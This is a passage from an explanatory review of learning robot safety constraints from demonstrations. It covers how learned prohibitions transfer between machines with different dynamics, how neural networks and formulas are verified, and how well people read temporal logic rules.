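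| Maze | Overlap, ICSDICE | Overlap, new method | Time, ICSDICE | Time, new method | Time, true map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0.28 | 0.59 | 17.4% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.72 | 20.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Disk | 0.43 | 0.82 | 14.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Zigzag | 0.40 | 0.70 | 20.9% | 9.3% | 6.0% |

Overlap, measured as intersection over union, averaged 0.707 for the new method and 0.425 for ICSDICE. Even with the true map, the robot committed some violations because it cut corners while following its planned route.

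The new method did better in every maze, but higher accuracy in a maze did not mean greater safety there. It recovered the disk most accurately and the first obstacle least accurately, yet its robot spent 8 percentage points more of its time in the forbidden region around the disk than a robot with the true map did, and only 2.4 points more around the obstacle. An error along a route the robot is likely to take adds more time in forbidden regions than a larger error in a corner it never visits.

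The overlap scores also don't measure whether a network forbids the right amount of floor, which is one of the hardest parts of the task. Because different methods produce costs on different scales, Zhang and colleagues marked the 15% of grid points with the highest costs as forbidden, for every method and every maze. The scores therefore test only whether a network ranks the forbidden points above the permitted ones. A network whose own cost limit forbids the entire maze would get the same score as one whose limit forbids nothing, if both ranked the points in the same order.

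The fixed share also limits the score. If the true obstacle covered 20% of the floor, a perfect ranking could reach only 0.75. If it covered exactly 15%, an overlap of 0.707 would mean the learner had found about 83% of the obstacle and about 17% of what it forbade was harmless. Whether that is good enough depends on where the harmless part lies. In the maze of Kim and colleagues, the single-job map had a similar overlap (36/51, or 0.71), but its false walls blocked most of the jobs.

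In the five control tasks, which used the network's own limit, the network learned its rule from permitted behaviour only. The rule then filtered out the steps it classified as forbidden from a mixture of safe and unsafe recordings, and a robot's policy learned from the remaining steps. The new method produced 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, with 2.8 violations per 1,000 steps against 87.5 for ICSDICE. The smallest was on HalfCheetah, with 54.3 against 83.0, a difference smaller than the typical variation between repetitions.

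To see what each part of the training contributed, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of recorded steps that the rule permitted. They separately measured how well the network ranked states, using the probability that a randomly chosen forbidden state received a higher cost than a randomly chosen permitted one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Training on the altered stretches alone made the network reject every step but gave the best average ranking, 0.778. Training on the balance conditions alone usually permitted too much and ranked states little better than chance on four of the five tasks. Training on both gave an average ranking of 0.749 and a more sensible limit.

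The network trained only on altered stretches led to zero violations on two tasks. It also earned almost no reward on them, because its robots hardly moved. On BlockedAnt, the full method cut violations by 81% compared with ICSDICE, although its ranking score was only 0.616. (The ant's rule in this experiment limited the speed of its joints instead of its position, so the result isn't comparable with the −2.05 in the earlier table.)

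HalfCheetah had the same rule in both experiments, so it offers the most direct comparison between the narrow class and the wide one. When the rule's form was known, one demonstration was enough to place the limit within 0.02 of the truth. A network trained on 50 demonstrations ranked states almost perfectly, at 0.993, but put the boundary in the wrong place: the learned rule permitted 36% of the recorded steps, while the true one permitted 51%. The wide class is valuable for curved obstacles of unknown form, but on this one-number rule it was less accurate than the narrow class despite having much more data.

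### Safe behaviour without a separate rule

When a network's boundary is hard to place, a designer might prefer to learn safe behaviour without learning an explicit rule. SafeQIL, a method from 2026, does this through Q-values. A Q-value estimates how good it is to take an action in a state and act well afterwards. In SafeQIL, it reflects both the reward and how safe the action appears from the demonstrations. The robot chooses actions with high Q-values, so it doesn't need a separate forbidden set.

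Kim and colleagues' argument for this approach is that exact recovery of a constraint is a "red herring" on realistic problems, because a robot needs to be right only about the states its reward will lead it towards. A method that never draws a boundary also avoids labelling unvisited parts of the floor as allowed or prohibited.

A Q-value that combines reward and safety is hard to reuse when the reward or the rules change, as was the learned penalty in the earlier example of a short route and a detour. If the manager changes the value of a delivery, the old Q-values no longer fit the new job, and nobody can recover the prohibition by subtracting the old reward from them unless the method kept reward and safety separate. The manager also can't add a second rule by simply forbidding whatever either rule forbids.

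Without a separate rule, it is also harder to tell why a robot behaves safely. Zhang and colleagues tested IQ-Learn, an older imitation method that learns Q-values and returns no explicit constraint. In the Wide maze, its robot spent only 0.1% of its time in the forbidden region, far less than a robot using the true map, but it reached the goal from just 5 of 20 starting points. The researchers could measure this behavior, but they had no learned forbidden region to compare with the real one to see whether it was too large.

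## Does a learned prohibition hold for a new task or a different machine?

The main reason to learn a separate rule, instead of building safety into a policy or its Q-values, is to reuse it. In their survey, Liu and colleagues state the usual expectation that a ban on a state will keep robots out of it in a new environment, whatever the rewards and the dynamics (how actions change the state). This mostly holds for a new task on the same machine, but it can fail on a different machine because a flexible learner may treat the limits of the demonstrators' machine as part of the rule.

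### A new task on the same machine

Peng and Billard taught a neural network to avoid four cups that formed two awkward shapes, then changed the robot's starting points and goals. The robot still avoided the cups, but they tested only one arrangement of objects.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general result. It compares a learned ban with a learned correction to the reward, which is a penalty like the one in the example of the short route and the detour. The correction takes less data to learn, with a bound on the number of samples that is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ is 0.9. But a change in rewards or dynamics can cancel the correction, whereas a hard ban still applies.

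The guarantee for bans covers a forbidden action only if the action would have yielded more reward than obeying the rule in both the old environment and the new one. If a new job gives the robot its first reason to drive behind a certain shelf, the guarantee doesn't cover a puddle there. It also doesn't cover soft constraints, although Yue and colleagues argue that a learned cost still works better than a correction when the rewards change.

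Yue and colleagues tested learned bans and learned reward corrections on four small grids. In the new environments, the robot took a random action 10% of the time instead of 5%, and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Robots that used the learned bans ended up with no violations and as much reward as the expert, while the reward corrections led to unsafe policies. However, the change in dynamics was small. Yue and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much reward a transferred ban can lose, which grows as the difference between the two environments' dynamics increases.

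### Braking distance becomes part of the rule

Suppose a car must not hit a wall. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a needs v²/2a to stop. At 10 metres per second, that is 10 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s² and 25 metres if it brakes at 2 m/s². At that speed, careful drivers stay at least 10 metres from the wall in the first car and at least 25 metres in the second. A learner given recordings of distance and speed will therefore infer a different prohibition for each car, although the wall is in the same place.

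For a car that must not hit a wall, control engineers would call contact with the wall the failure set. The backward reachable tube includes the failure set and every combination of distance and speed from which the car can no longer stop in time. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri et al., 2025) shows that inverse constrained learning recovers the tube rather than the failure set alone.

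They first prove that a demonstrator who avoids only the failure set has exactly the same best policies as one who avoids the whole tube. A policy that never fails can't enter the tube, since failure would then be unavoidable. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. The same reasoning applies to any set that contains the failure set and fits within the tube. Recordings from one machine therefore can't distinguish between these sets, so the prohibited set is not identifiable.

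Their theorem shows which of these sets the learner returns under ideal conditions. It assumes that the class contains every possible function of the state, that the demonstrators' behaviour is varied enough to cover every state outside the tube, and that the program solves each step exactly. The argument has three steps:

1. The learner starts with no prohibition and trains a policy that values randomness as well as reward. This policy visits every state with some probability, including states in the tube.
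2. The learner finds the cost function that best separates its own states from the demonstrators'. With an unrestricted class, the best cost for a state is log(L/D), where L is how often the learner visits it and D is how often the demonstrators do.
3. Demonstrators never enter the tube, so D is zero there and the cost is infinite. Everywhere else it is finite.

The states with infinite cost are exactly those in the tube. If there are several tasks, the demonstrations for all of them combined must cover the safe states, but those for each task need not. Like the cautious learner with an unrestricted class, this learner forbids any state missing from the demonstrations, and even complete demonstrations contain no state in the tube.

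The tube is useful on the original machine because the robot can use it to check whether it can still avoid failure from its current state. Qadri and colleagues also point out that a policy search should need fewer samples when it can skip states where failure is unavoidable, and that constraint learning can be used to estimate a tube when the failure set isn't known in advance.

### Two cars and a round obstacle

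The researchers tested the theory on two simulated cars that had to stay out of a circle of radius 1. A car's state was its position and heading. Each car moved forward at 0.6 by default. The agile car could raise or lower that speed by up to 1.5 and turn at a rate of up to 1.5, while both limits were 0.7 for the other car. The agile car could therefore reverse at up to 0.9, but the other could reverse at only 0.1. Disturbances could push either car by up to 0.6 along each axis, so the less agile car could not back away from the obstacle against a strong push.

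The researchers trained an expert driver for each car and collected about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. They then trained three-layer networks with the multi-task game of Kim and colleagues, using three random seeds. They also computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. The learned regions looked similar to the tubes, and the region for the less agile car was larger, as the theory predicts.

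The numerical scores are less informative about the theory because they compare the learned regions with the obstacle, not the tube. They include precision, the share of forbidden states that lie inside the obstacle, and recall, the share of the obstacle that the rule forbids. A perfectly learned tube would have a recall of 1 and a precision below 1, but so could an overly cautious network. The evidence that the learned regions match the tube therefore comes mainly from the pictures. Qadri and colleagues attribute the classification errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the demonstrations because every task required a full round of reinforcement learning.

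The computed tube contains every state from which the worst possible disturbances would cause a collision. If the disturbances during the demonstrations were milder, an expert could enter some of those states and escape, and the learner would have evidence that those states were permitted.

Qadri and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because they often used agile machines. A robot that can stop or turn almost at once has a tube barely larger than the obstacle.

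### Which transfers are safe?

The braking example applies a rule learned on one car to another. The table gives distances from the wall at 10 metres per second. A planner looks ahead and chooses a course that never breaks the learned rule, while a filter checks only whether the car's current state breaks it.

| Rule learned on | Rule used on | Distance the car needs | Distance the planner keeps | Distance the filter requires |
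|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car that stops at once | Car braking at 2 m/s² | 25 m | 25 m | 0 m |
| Car braking at 5 m/s² | Car braking at 2 m/s² | 25 m | 25 m | 10 m |
| Car braking at 2 m/s² | Car braking at 5 m/s² | 10 m | 25 m | 25 m |

In the first row, the learned rule is the failure set itself, so a planner that models the new car's brakes finds the right policy. Qadri and colleagues treat this transfer as harmless.

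The paper's own lemma suggests that transfers like the second row, from a moderately agile machine to a less agile one, are not over-cautious, although the paper describes them that way. If the weaker car starts braking 25 metres away, it has slowed to 6.3 metres per second by the time it is 10 metres away, and at that speed the learned rule requires only 4 metres. The rule never forces it to brake earlier than it needs to. More generally, if the original machine can do everything the new one can, the learned set lies between the failure set and the new machine's tube, and sets in that range don't change the best policies.

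The same transfer is dangerous with a filter. The filter lets the weaker car approach at full speed until it is 10 metres from the wall, and even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at 7.7 metres per second. In the first version of their paper, Qadri and colleagues warned that a less agile robot would probably enter unsafe regions during training if it used an agile robot's rule. That warning is compatible with the lemma, which concerns the best policy, not the states a robot tries while learning. A planner that ignores momentum can cause similar trouble even with a perfect map, as when Zhang and colleagues' robots cut corners in the mazes.

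In the third row, the transferred rule is over-cautious. At 10 metres from the wall, the car with better brakes could safely travel at 10 metres per second, but the rule limits it to 6.3. Sometimes no policy can satisfy the transferred rule. If this car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, it has already broken the rule, although it could stop with 5 metres to spare. The rule can also block a task permanently. Suppose a large forklift can't pass safely through a narrow gap at any speed or angle. A rule learned from its drivers forbids entering the gap, so a small robot that follows the rule can't reach a shelf if the gap is its only route there.

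If one machine brakes better and the other turns better, neither machine's tube necessarily contains the other's. A prohibition transferred from either machine to the other can then be too cautious.

### What would a rule on position alone return?

The theorem depends on a class that can give the same position different costs at different speeds and headings. Qadri and colleagues did not test a class that uses only position, but their proof suggests what a learner would recover with one. The rest of this part is reasoning, not a reported result.

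A rule on position must permit every place a demonstrator has been, whatever their speed there. At 0.1 metres per second, the car with good brakes can stop within 1 millimetre and the other within 2.5 millimetres. If some drivers creep right up to the wall, both sets of recordings lead to practically the same forbidden region, the wall itself.

The two simulated cars should give a similar result. Just outside the circle, even the less agile car can escape if it faces outwards, because it can drive at up to 1.3 and the strongest combined push is about 0.85. Every position outside the circle is therefore safe for at least one heading. With full coverage, a position-only learner would forbid the same circle, which is the failure set, for both cars. That rule would transfer in either direction to a planner that knows the new car's dynamics. A learner with an unrestricted class would instead recover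 a tube specific to one car.

This advantage has limits:

- Demonstrators have to visit the places in question. If nobody ever stops closer than 2 metres to the wall, a cautious learner will put the limit there. In the car experiment, some trips would probably have to start beside the obstacle and lead away from it.
- Some machines can't slow down. A fixed-wing drone has to turn well before it reaches a wall, so its recordings may contain no positions near the wall, and its turning margin will remain in the rule.
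- A real network doesn't produce infinite costs. An unconstrained learner reaches the wall at every speed and careful demonstrators only at low speed, so log(L/D) may be high near the wall without being infinite. A cutoff could then forbid a strip of permitted floor.

A class of rules based only on position also can't express the warehouse's speed limit near people. If the learner uses speed as well, recordings from one robot may not be enough to tell whether the operators slow down because of a rule or because the robot has poor brakes.

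A designer can keep the wider class if the learner may answer "unsure", as the box learner of Chou and colleagues does. The true failure set always fits the demonstrations, so the learner never marks the braking margin as certainly forbidden and answers "unsure" there instead. Its certain answers still describe the wall when the machine changes.

### Two proposed remedies

Qadri and colleagues suggest learning the rule on features that don't depend on the dynamics, as researchers often do when they learn rewards. They also require that the new machine be able to match the demonstrators' behaviour on those features. In the wall example, position doesn't depend on the dynamics. If the feature is the time spent in a doorway, the new machine may be unable to match the demonstrators, because a slow robot can't get through as quickly as they did.

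Another option is a feature that adjusts to each machine, such as the distance to the nearest solid object minus the machine's stopping distance. A rule that keeps this value above zero gives both cars the correct margin. But the designer must know the stopping distance, and the machine must be able to sense the danger, which it can do for a wall but not for a slippery patch that looks like dry floor.

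In Cho and colleagues' peg task, the logical rule carried over from simulation to a real arm, which gives some support for choosing features this way. The peg's distances from the hole and the gripper describe the contact to maintain but little of the arm's motion. Cho and colleagues did not compare this rule with one learned on the arm's joint angles.

The second suggestion is to learn a rule on each of several different machines and forbid only what all the rules forbid. The program would do this by taking the lowest learned cost for each state. Every true tube contains the failure set, so their overlap does too, and the overlap should come closer to the failure set as the machines become more varied.

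In the braking example, the overlap is just the tube of the car with better brakes, because that tube lies entirely inside the other. At 10 metres per second, the rule still requires 10 metres. Adding a third car with worse brakes would not change this. Adding a machine with a different strength would help, such as one that brakes poorly but swerves quickly around a post, or one that can stop almost at once.

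Taking the lowest cost removes unnecessary caution but risks permitting real violations. Suppose five networks each miss 5% of the obstacle and wrongly forbid 20% of the safe floor, and their errors are independent. The combined rule wrongly forbids only 0.03% of the safe floor, but it misses about 23% of the obstacle. Fitting one network to the demonstrations from all the machines might work better, since a single shared network outperformed separate ones in the multi-task maze. However, the maze experiment used only one kind of robot, and Qadri and colleagues leave their own proposal for future work.

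### Few tests change the machine

Anwar and colleagues ran one of the earlier tests of whether a learned constraint transfers between different bodies. Their network had learned a limit on horizontal position from a simulated four-legged ant, and they applied this limit to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot. The point robot shares little of the ant's state, so for that test they retrained the network on the ant's position alone. Both new robots performed about as well as experts. Two rival methods also led to no violations, but their rules were so strict that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint.

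*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) repeated both transfers with four neural methods and ten random seeds. Its new method did slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues, and much better than the other two, with higher reward and fewer violations. One of those two was a version of a method that had produced no violations in the earlier tests, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on training details.

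These experiments show that a neural constraint can work on a different body, but they are a weak test of the problem that Qadri and colleagues describe. The true rule was a limit on one coordinate, and the robots probably needed little room to stop. The damaged ant was also less agile than the original machine, and the lemma suggests that transfer in this direction is harmless for a policy that plans ahead. For the point robot, the researchers had removed speed from the network's input, so the learned rule could not include a margin that varied with speed.

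More recent comparisons of simple and neural constraints mostly keep the machine the same. Cho and colleagues' logical rules transferred better than neural ones to larger workspaces, wavy surfaces and steeper holes, but the main comparison did not change the robot. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested both a known form and a neural network, but they did not transfer rules between machines either. They scored their maze constraints at zero velocity, where a robot needs no braking distance, so a network that had learned the obstacle could receive the same score as one that had learned the whole tube.

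None of these studies tests a simple rule and a neural rule, both learned from the same demonstrations, on a machine with different dynamics. In 2025, Yue and colleagues described the transfer of constraints to new environments as largely unexplored. The two cars in Qadri and colleagues' study would suit such a test because their true tubes are known and a position-only network could learn from the existing demonstrations.

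## Can a machine or a person check a learned prohibition?

Before relying on a learned rule, the warehouse manager needs to check whether the robot obeys it and whether it is the rule the operators were following. Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) treat validation as a human task because it means checking whether a system does what people need. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who observed that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them.

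Proving that a robot obeys a learned prohibition doesn't prove that the prohibition is correct. With the earlier learner that could return only one rectangle, a program could prove that the robot never enters that rectangle, but the robot would still drive into the second puddle, in an aisle the learner had wrongly classified as safe.

A machine can do part of the validation if the manager can write down something the rule must guarantee, such as "never above 0.5 metres per second within 3 metres of a person". The machine then checks containment, which means that the written requirement permits everything the learned rule permits. This doesn't help with the slippery patch, because nobody can say in advance where it is.

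### Checking boxes, linear limits and formulas

Containment is easiest to check for boxes. One box lies inside another if, for every feature, its lower limit is no lower than the other's and its upper limit is no higher, so checking d features takes 2d comparisons.

For linear limits, the program solves a linear program, which finds the largest value of a weighted sum under linear conditions. The budget rule learned from three operators is an example. If x is the average number of seconds per run near people and y the number on worn flooring, the rule permits all non-negative totals with

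x + y ≤ 8, x ≤ 3y, y ≤ 3x

Suppose an insurer requires 2x + y ≤ 15. The largest value of 2x + y must occur at a corner of the permitted triangle. It is 0 at (0, 0), 10 at (2, 6) and 14 at (6, 2), so the learned rule guarantees the requirement. The solver can also supply a short proof. Multiplying the first condition by 7/4 and the second by 1/4, then adding them, gives

2x + y = (7/4)(x + y) + (1/4)(x − 3y) ≤ (7/4)·8 + 0 = 14

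Anyone can check this line without trusting the solver. If the insurer required x + 2y ≤ 12 instead, the program would return (2, 6) as a counterexample, because x + 2y is 14 there. One of the demonstrators drove that way, so the manager would have to decide whether that operator or the insurer was wrong.

To check the speed limit near people in a decision tree like that of Baert and colleagues, the program goes through the permitted boxes one at a time. A box passes if its highest speed is at most 0.5 or its shortest distance is at least 3. Checking five hundred boxes takes at most a thousand comparisons.

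Checking whether a list of forbidden boxes completely covers a known hazard can be much harder, because several boxes may cover it together even if none covers it alone. One method cuts the space along every side of every box and tests each piece. This can produce up to (2k + 1)^d pieces for k boxes and d features. Ten boxes give at most 441 pieces on a floor plan, which has two features, but up to about 86 million with six features.

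For a temporal formula, the program uses *model checking*. It pairs each state of the robot's model with each memory state of the formula's automaton and searches for a path to "violated". Suppose the robot's controller sends it to the sink after it has touched chemicals, but skips the wash if the sink is occupied. With four locations and three memory states there are at most 12 pairs to consider, or 24 if the model also records whether the sink is free. Starting clean in the hall, the search finds this path:

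1. the robot enters the chemicals room and becomes contaminated;
2. it returns to the hall and finds the sink occupied;
3. it enters the food store while contaminated.

If the search had found no such path, the rule would hold for runs of any length. The search gets harder as the number of states grows. Each yes-or-no fact added to the model can double that number, so ten more facts can multiply the work by 1,024. Long formulas can also produce very large automata.

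### Why networks are harder

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A unit is active when z is positive. For any fixed set of active units, the network is linear and a linear program can settle the question. But *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a solver may have to consider every combination of active and inactive units. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

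Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking such networks is NP-complete. Their proof shows how to turn any problem of a kind called 3-SAT into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. For each clause, the network computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

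Each q is 1 if its part of the clause is true and 0 if false. The output y is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. The network then adds the y values for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies every clause. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that could check every ReLU network efficiently could therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently, and with it every other problem in NP.

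Lists of forbidden boxes are just as hard to check in the worst case. If a, b and c each range from 0 to 1 and count as true at ½ or above, the clause "a or b or c" is false exactly in the box where all three are below ½. A list that forbids one such box for each clause permits some state only if all the clauses can be true at once. With many features, it can be hard to tell whether a list permits anything, even when each box is readable on its own. Single boxes and linear limits stay easy to check with many features.

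In practice, programs avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. Suppose x is the robot's sideways position in metres from the middle of an aisle, and a tiny network computes the cost

c(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The rule forbids any position with a cost above 1.5, and the manager wants to know whether it permits every position within 1 metre of the middle. *Bound propagation* passes the whole range from −1 to 1 through the network. Each of the two units has an output between 0 and 1, so the cost is at most 2. Because 2 is above 1.5, this bound doesn't settle the question. The bound is loose because the two units can't both output 1 at the same position.

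*Branch and bound* splits the range and repeats the check on each part. The second unit outputs 0 to the right of the middle, so the cost there is at most 1. The first unit outputs 0 to the left, which gives the same bound. Both halves pass, so the whole range passes. A larger network may need many splits. The program stops early if it finds a counterexample.

Katz and colleagues designed their program, Reluplex, to postpone splitting too. It starts with tentative values for all the units, repairs those that break the network's equations, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs aren't enough. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes this as another form of the same general method.

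### What verifiers can do now

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft about collisions. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about four and a half days of computing and timed out on the other four.

The networks in this system, called ACAS Xu, are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the main track, which had 24 sets of problems, up from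 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

The table shows the winner's results on seven of these sets.

| Queries about | Proved | Refuted by a counterexample | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Neural safety certificates for controllers | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 3-SAT problems written as networks | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Indoor images under tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 1 |
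| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers, chosen to include hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, with networks using mostly two-valued weights | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The 3-SAT problems had up to 100 variables, so worst-case hardness does not make every such problem impractical to solve. The safety certificates are the closest to learned prohibitions. Each is a small network that identifies safe states from two to six measurements, and the program must check it over the entire bounded state space. Today's verifiers should therefore be able to check learned cost functions of similar size and type.

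SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows what splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It settled 1,551 queries, or 46%. On the safety certificates, it found all six counterexamples but proved none of the six correct certificates.

Verifiers can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. An early-stage tool had 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none in the main track, although its two developers built it with an AI coding agent in two months.

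Disagreement between tools helps expose mistakes only if some tool can produce a valid counterexample. One entry answered "proved" to all 200 vision transformer queries, while the winner gave that answer to 123. That set excludes most queries with counterexamples, so it can't show whether the extra answers are sound. The organisers eventually want to require a checkable proof with every "proved" answer, like the line of arithmetic for the insurer's limit.

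A verified answer may still need human judgement. In tests of ACAS Xu, Katz and colleagues found that 35 networks broke a requirement that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The program had correctly found the mismatch, but they later decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the requirement too strict, because the networks were strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice.

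### The machine around the rule

To prove that the robot obeys a rule, a program also needs a model of how the robot moves. The safety certificates in the competition come combined with a controller and a model of the machine's motion. The program checks that every state the certificate accepts satisfies the constraint and leads to another accepted state. If both hold, the modelled machine stays safe if it starts in an accepted state.

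A proof applies to the real system only as far as the model it uses is accurate. For another set of queries, about a flying quadrotor, the designers replaced the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which made the problem easier for verifiers. Errors in that approximation could make a proof wrong about the real quadrotor. In the warehouse, a proof that assumes dry-floor braking may not hold on a wet floor.

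Sensors cause a similar problem. If a person is 2.9 metres away but the robot measures 3.2, the robot can move at 1.5 metres per second and obey the learned speed rule while breaking the real one. If the manager knows that the error never exceeds 0.3 metres, the robot can apply the limit whenever it measures 3.3 metres or less. Such a bound is much harder to establish for a network that estimates distance from a camera image.

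The indoor-image results in the table show that current proofs about perception cover only very small camera movements. Each query tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner settled 99 of 100 queries, but the movements tested are smaller than those a robot's camera makes when the robot rolls over a joint in the floor.

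Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network under test. In a set of queries about steering an aircraft along a taxiway, the generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. The program can then check whole ranges of positions, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce.

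### Can people check a formula?

Researchers often describe logical formulas as interpretable because they are short and every symbol has a meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of interpretability in 25 temporal logic papers that claimed it. Three of the papers cited research on people to support the claim, and none had tested its formulas on anyone other than its authors.

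They then ran a test with 62 adults, some recruited from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 cases from a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Each case showed a map and a formula in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move. The participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the formula would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey it.

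On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the formulas in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

The participants also leaned towards that answer. Most of their answers about valid formulas were right, but most were wrong when a formula allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For a prohibition, this is the more dangerous error, because the reader approves a rule that allows harm.

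Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The length of the formula, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, also made no significant difference, though there was a slight trend towards more mistakes on longer formulas.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who knew the most were highly confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. A manager therefore can't use an expert's confidence to decide which rules to recheck.

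Hurley and colleagues tested whether practice with examples would help. Each of their 55 participants judged ten formulas for a simpler game, in which an agent had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from red players. Two groups had to support each "valid" answer with three winning routes and each "invalid" answer with one losing route. In one of these groups, a program also checked that each route obeyed the formula.

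| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judged the formula without supplying routes | 62% |
| Supplied routes, no feedback | 66% |
| Supplied routes, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because the earlier test offered three answers, and Hurley and colleagues left out participants who had stopped engaging with the task. The exercise also had a built-in weakness, because three winning routes don't prove that a formula is valid when a single losing route would prove it invalid.

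### How readers go wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic, the language of the food store rule. They began the project after a roboticist gave a talk whose short introduction to the logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They first ran a survey to collect common mistakes, then tested 57 students taking a logic course, 29 researchers who knew the logic, and later another 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

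| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Translate English into a formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

A manager who reviews a learned formula has to read it correctly, while one who has a program check it has to write the requirement correctly. Using a program may therefore replace one source of human error with a worse one.

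The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". In the warehouse, the rule would then read

chemicals → not( (not wash) U food )

Removing the G at the front shortens the formula from eight parts to seven but makes it far more dangerous, because it then applies only to the first step of a run. If the robot starts anywhere other than among the chemicals, the formula forbids nothing.

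Another common mistake concerned "until". The formula p U q requires q to happen eventually, but about half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 missed this when translating into English. Someone who misreads the food store rule in this way would think the robot must wash after touching chemicals even if it never goes near the food, and might reject a correct rule for forbidding the robot to park for the night.

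People can still use temporal logic for some tasks. According to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic could use a system called ASQ-IT to make formal queries about an agent's behaviour and understand the results. Some confused "behind" with "in front of", and others ignored the constraints they could place on the agent's run. Asking to see a kind of behaviour is also easier than judging everything a formula allows.

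That difference suggests having a program search for runs that obey the learned formula and show them to the manager, who then judges one run at a time. Siu and colleagues recommend pairing formulas with examples and asking people to choose between several formulas instead of approving one. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes brief explanations that link each part of a formula to the original request, and diagrams that show the formula as a timeline. Since plain English did not improve accuracy in the 2023 test, these aids need testing on people before anyone relies on them.

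The experiments give little support to the idea that a formula is interpretable because it is short. A reader can know what every symbol means and still overlook one of the many runs the formula permits. The results are weaker evidence about boxes and single speed limits, which no participant had to check. Checking a box, such as a rectangle marked on the floor, doesn't require imagining sequences of events.

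### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for choosing a readable class from the start. She objects to the common practice of training a complicated model and then adding a simpler one to explain it. The simpler model is sometimes wrong about what the original will do, unless the two always agree, in which case the designer could use the simpler model on its own.

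Suppose a network traces the slippery patch and a second program summarises the result as a rectangle that agrees with the network on 95% of the floor. The manager then checks a different rule from the one the robot uses, and the 5% where the two disagree may include the cells that matter most.

Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, they often include a simple one. In one of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool used in US courts. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the same reasoning to high-stakes decisions in general, where even one error may be unacceptable, and argues that a black box is probably never necessary for them.

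This argument needs care when the model is a learned prohibition. A model that predicts re-arrest can be tested on new people whose outcomes are known, but obedient demonstrations contain no forbidden states, so two rules can fit them equally well and still disagree about which states are forbidden. On the 5 by 5 floor, for example, only one rectangle explained both detours, but it was wrong if the patch was L-shaped.

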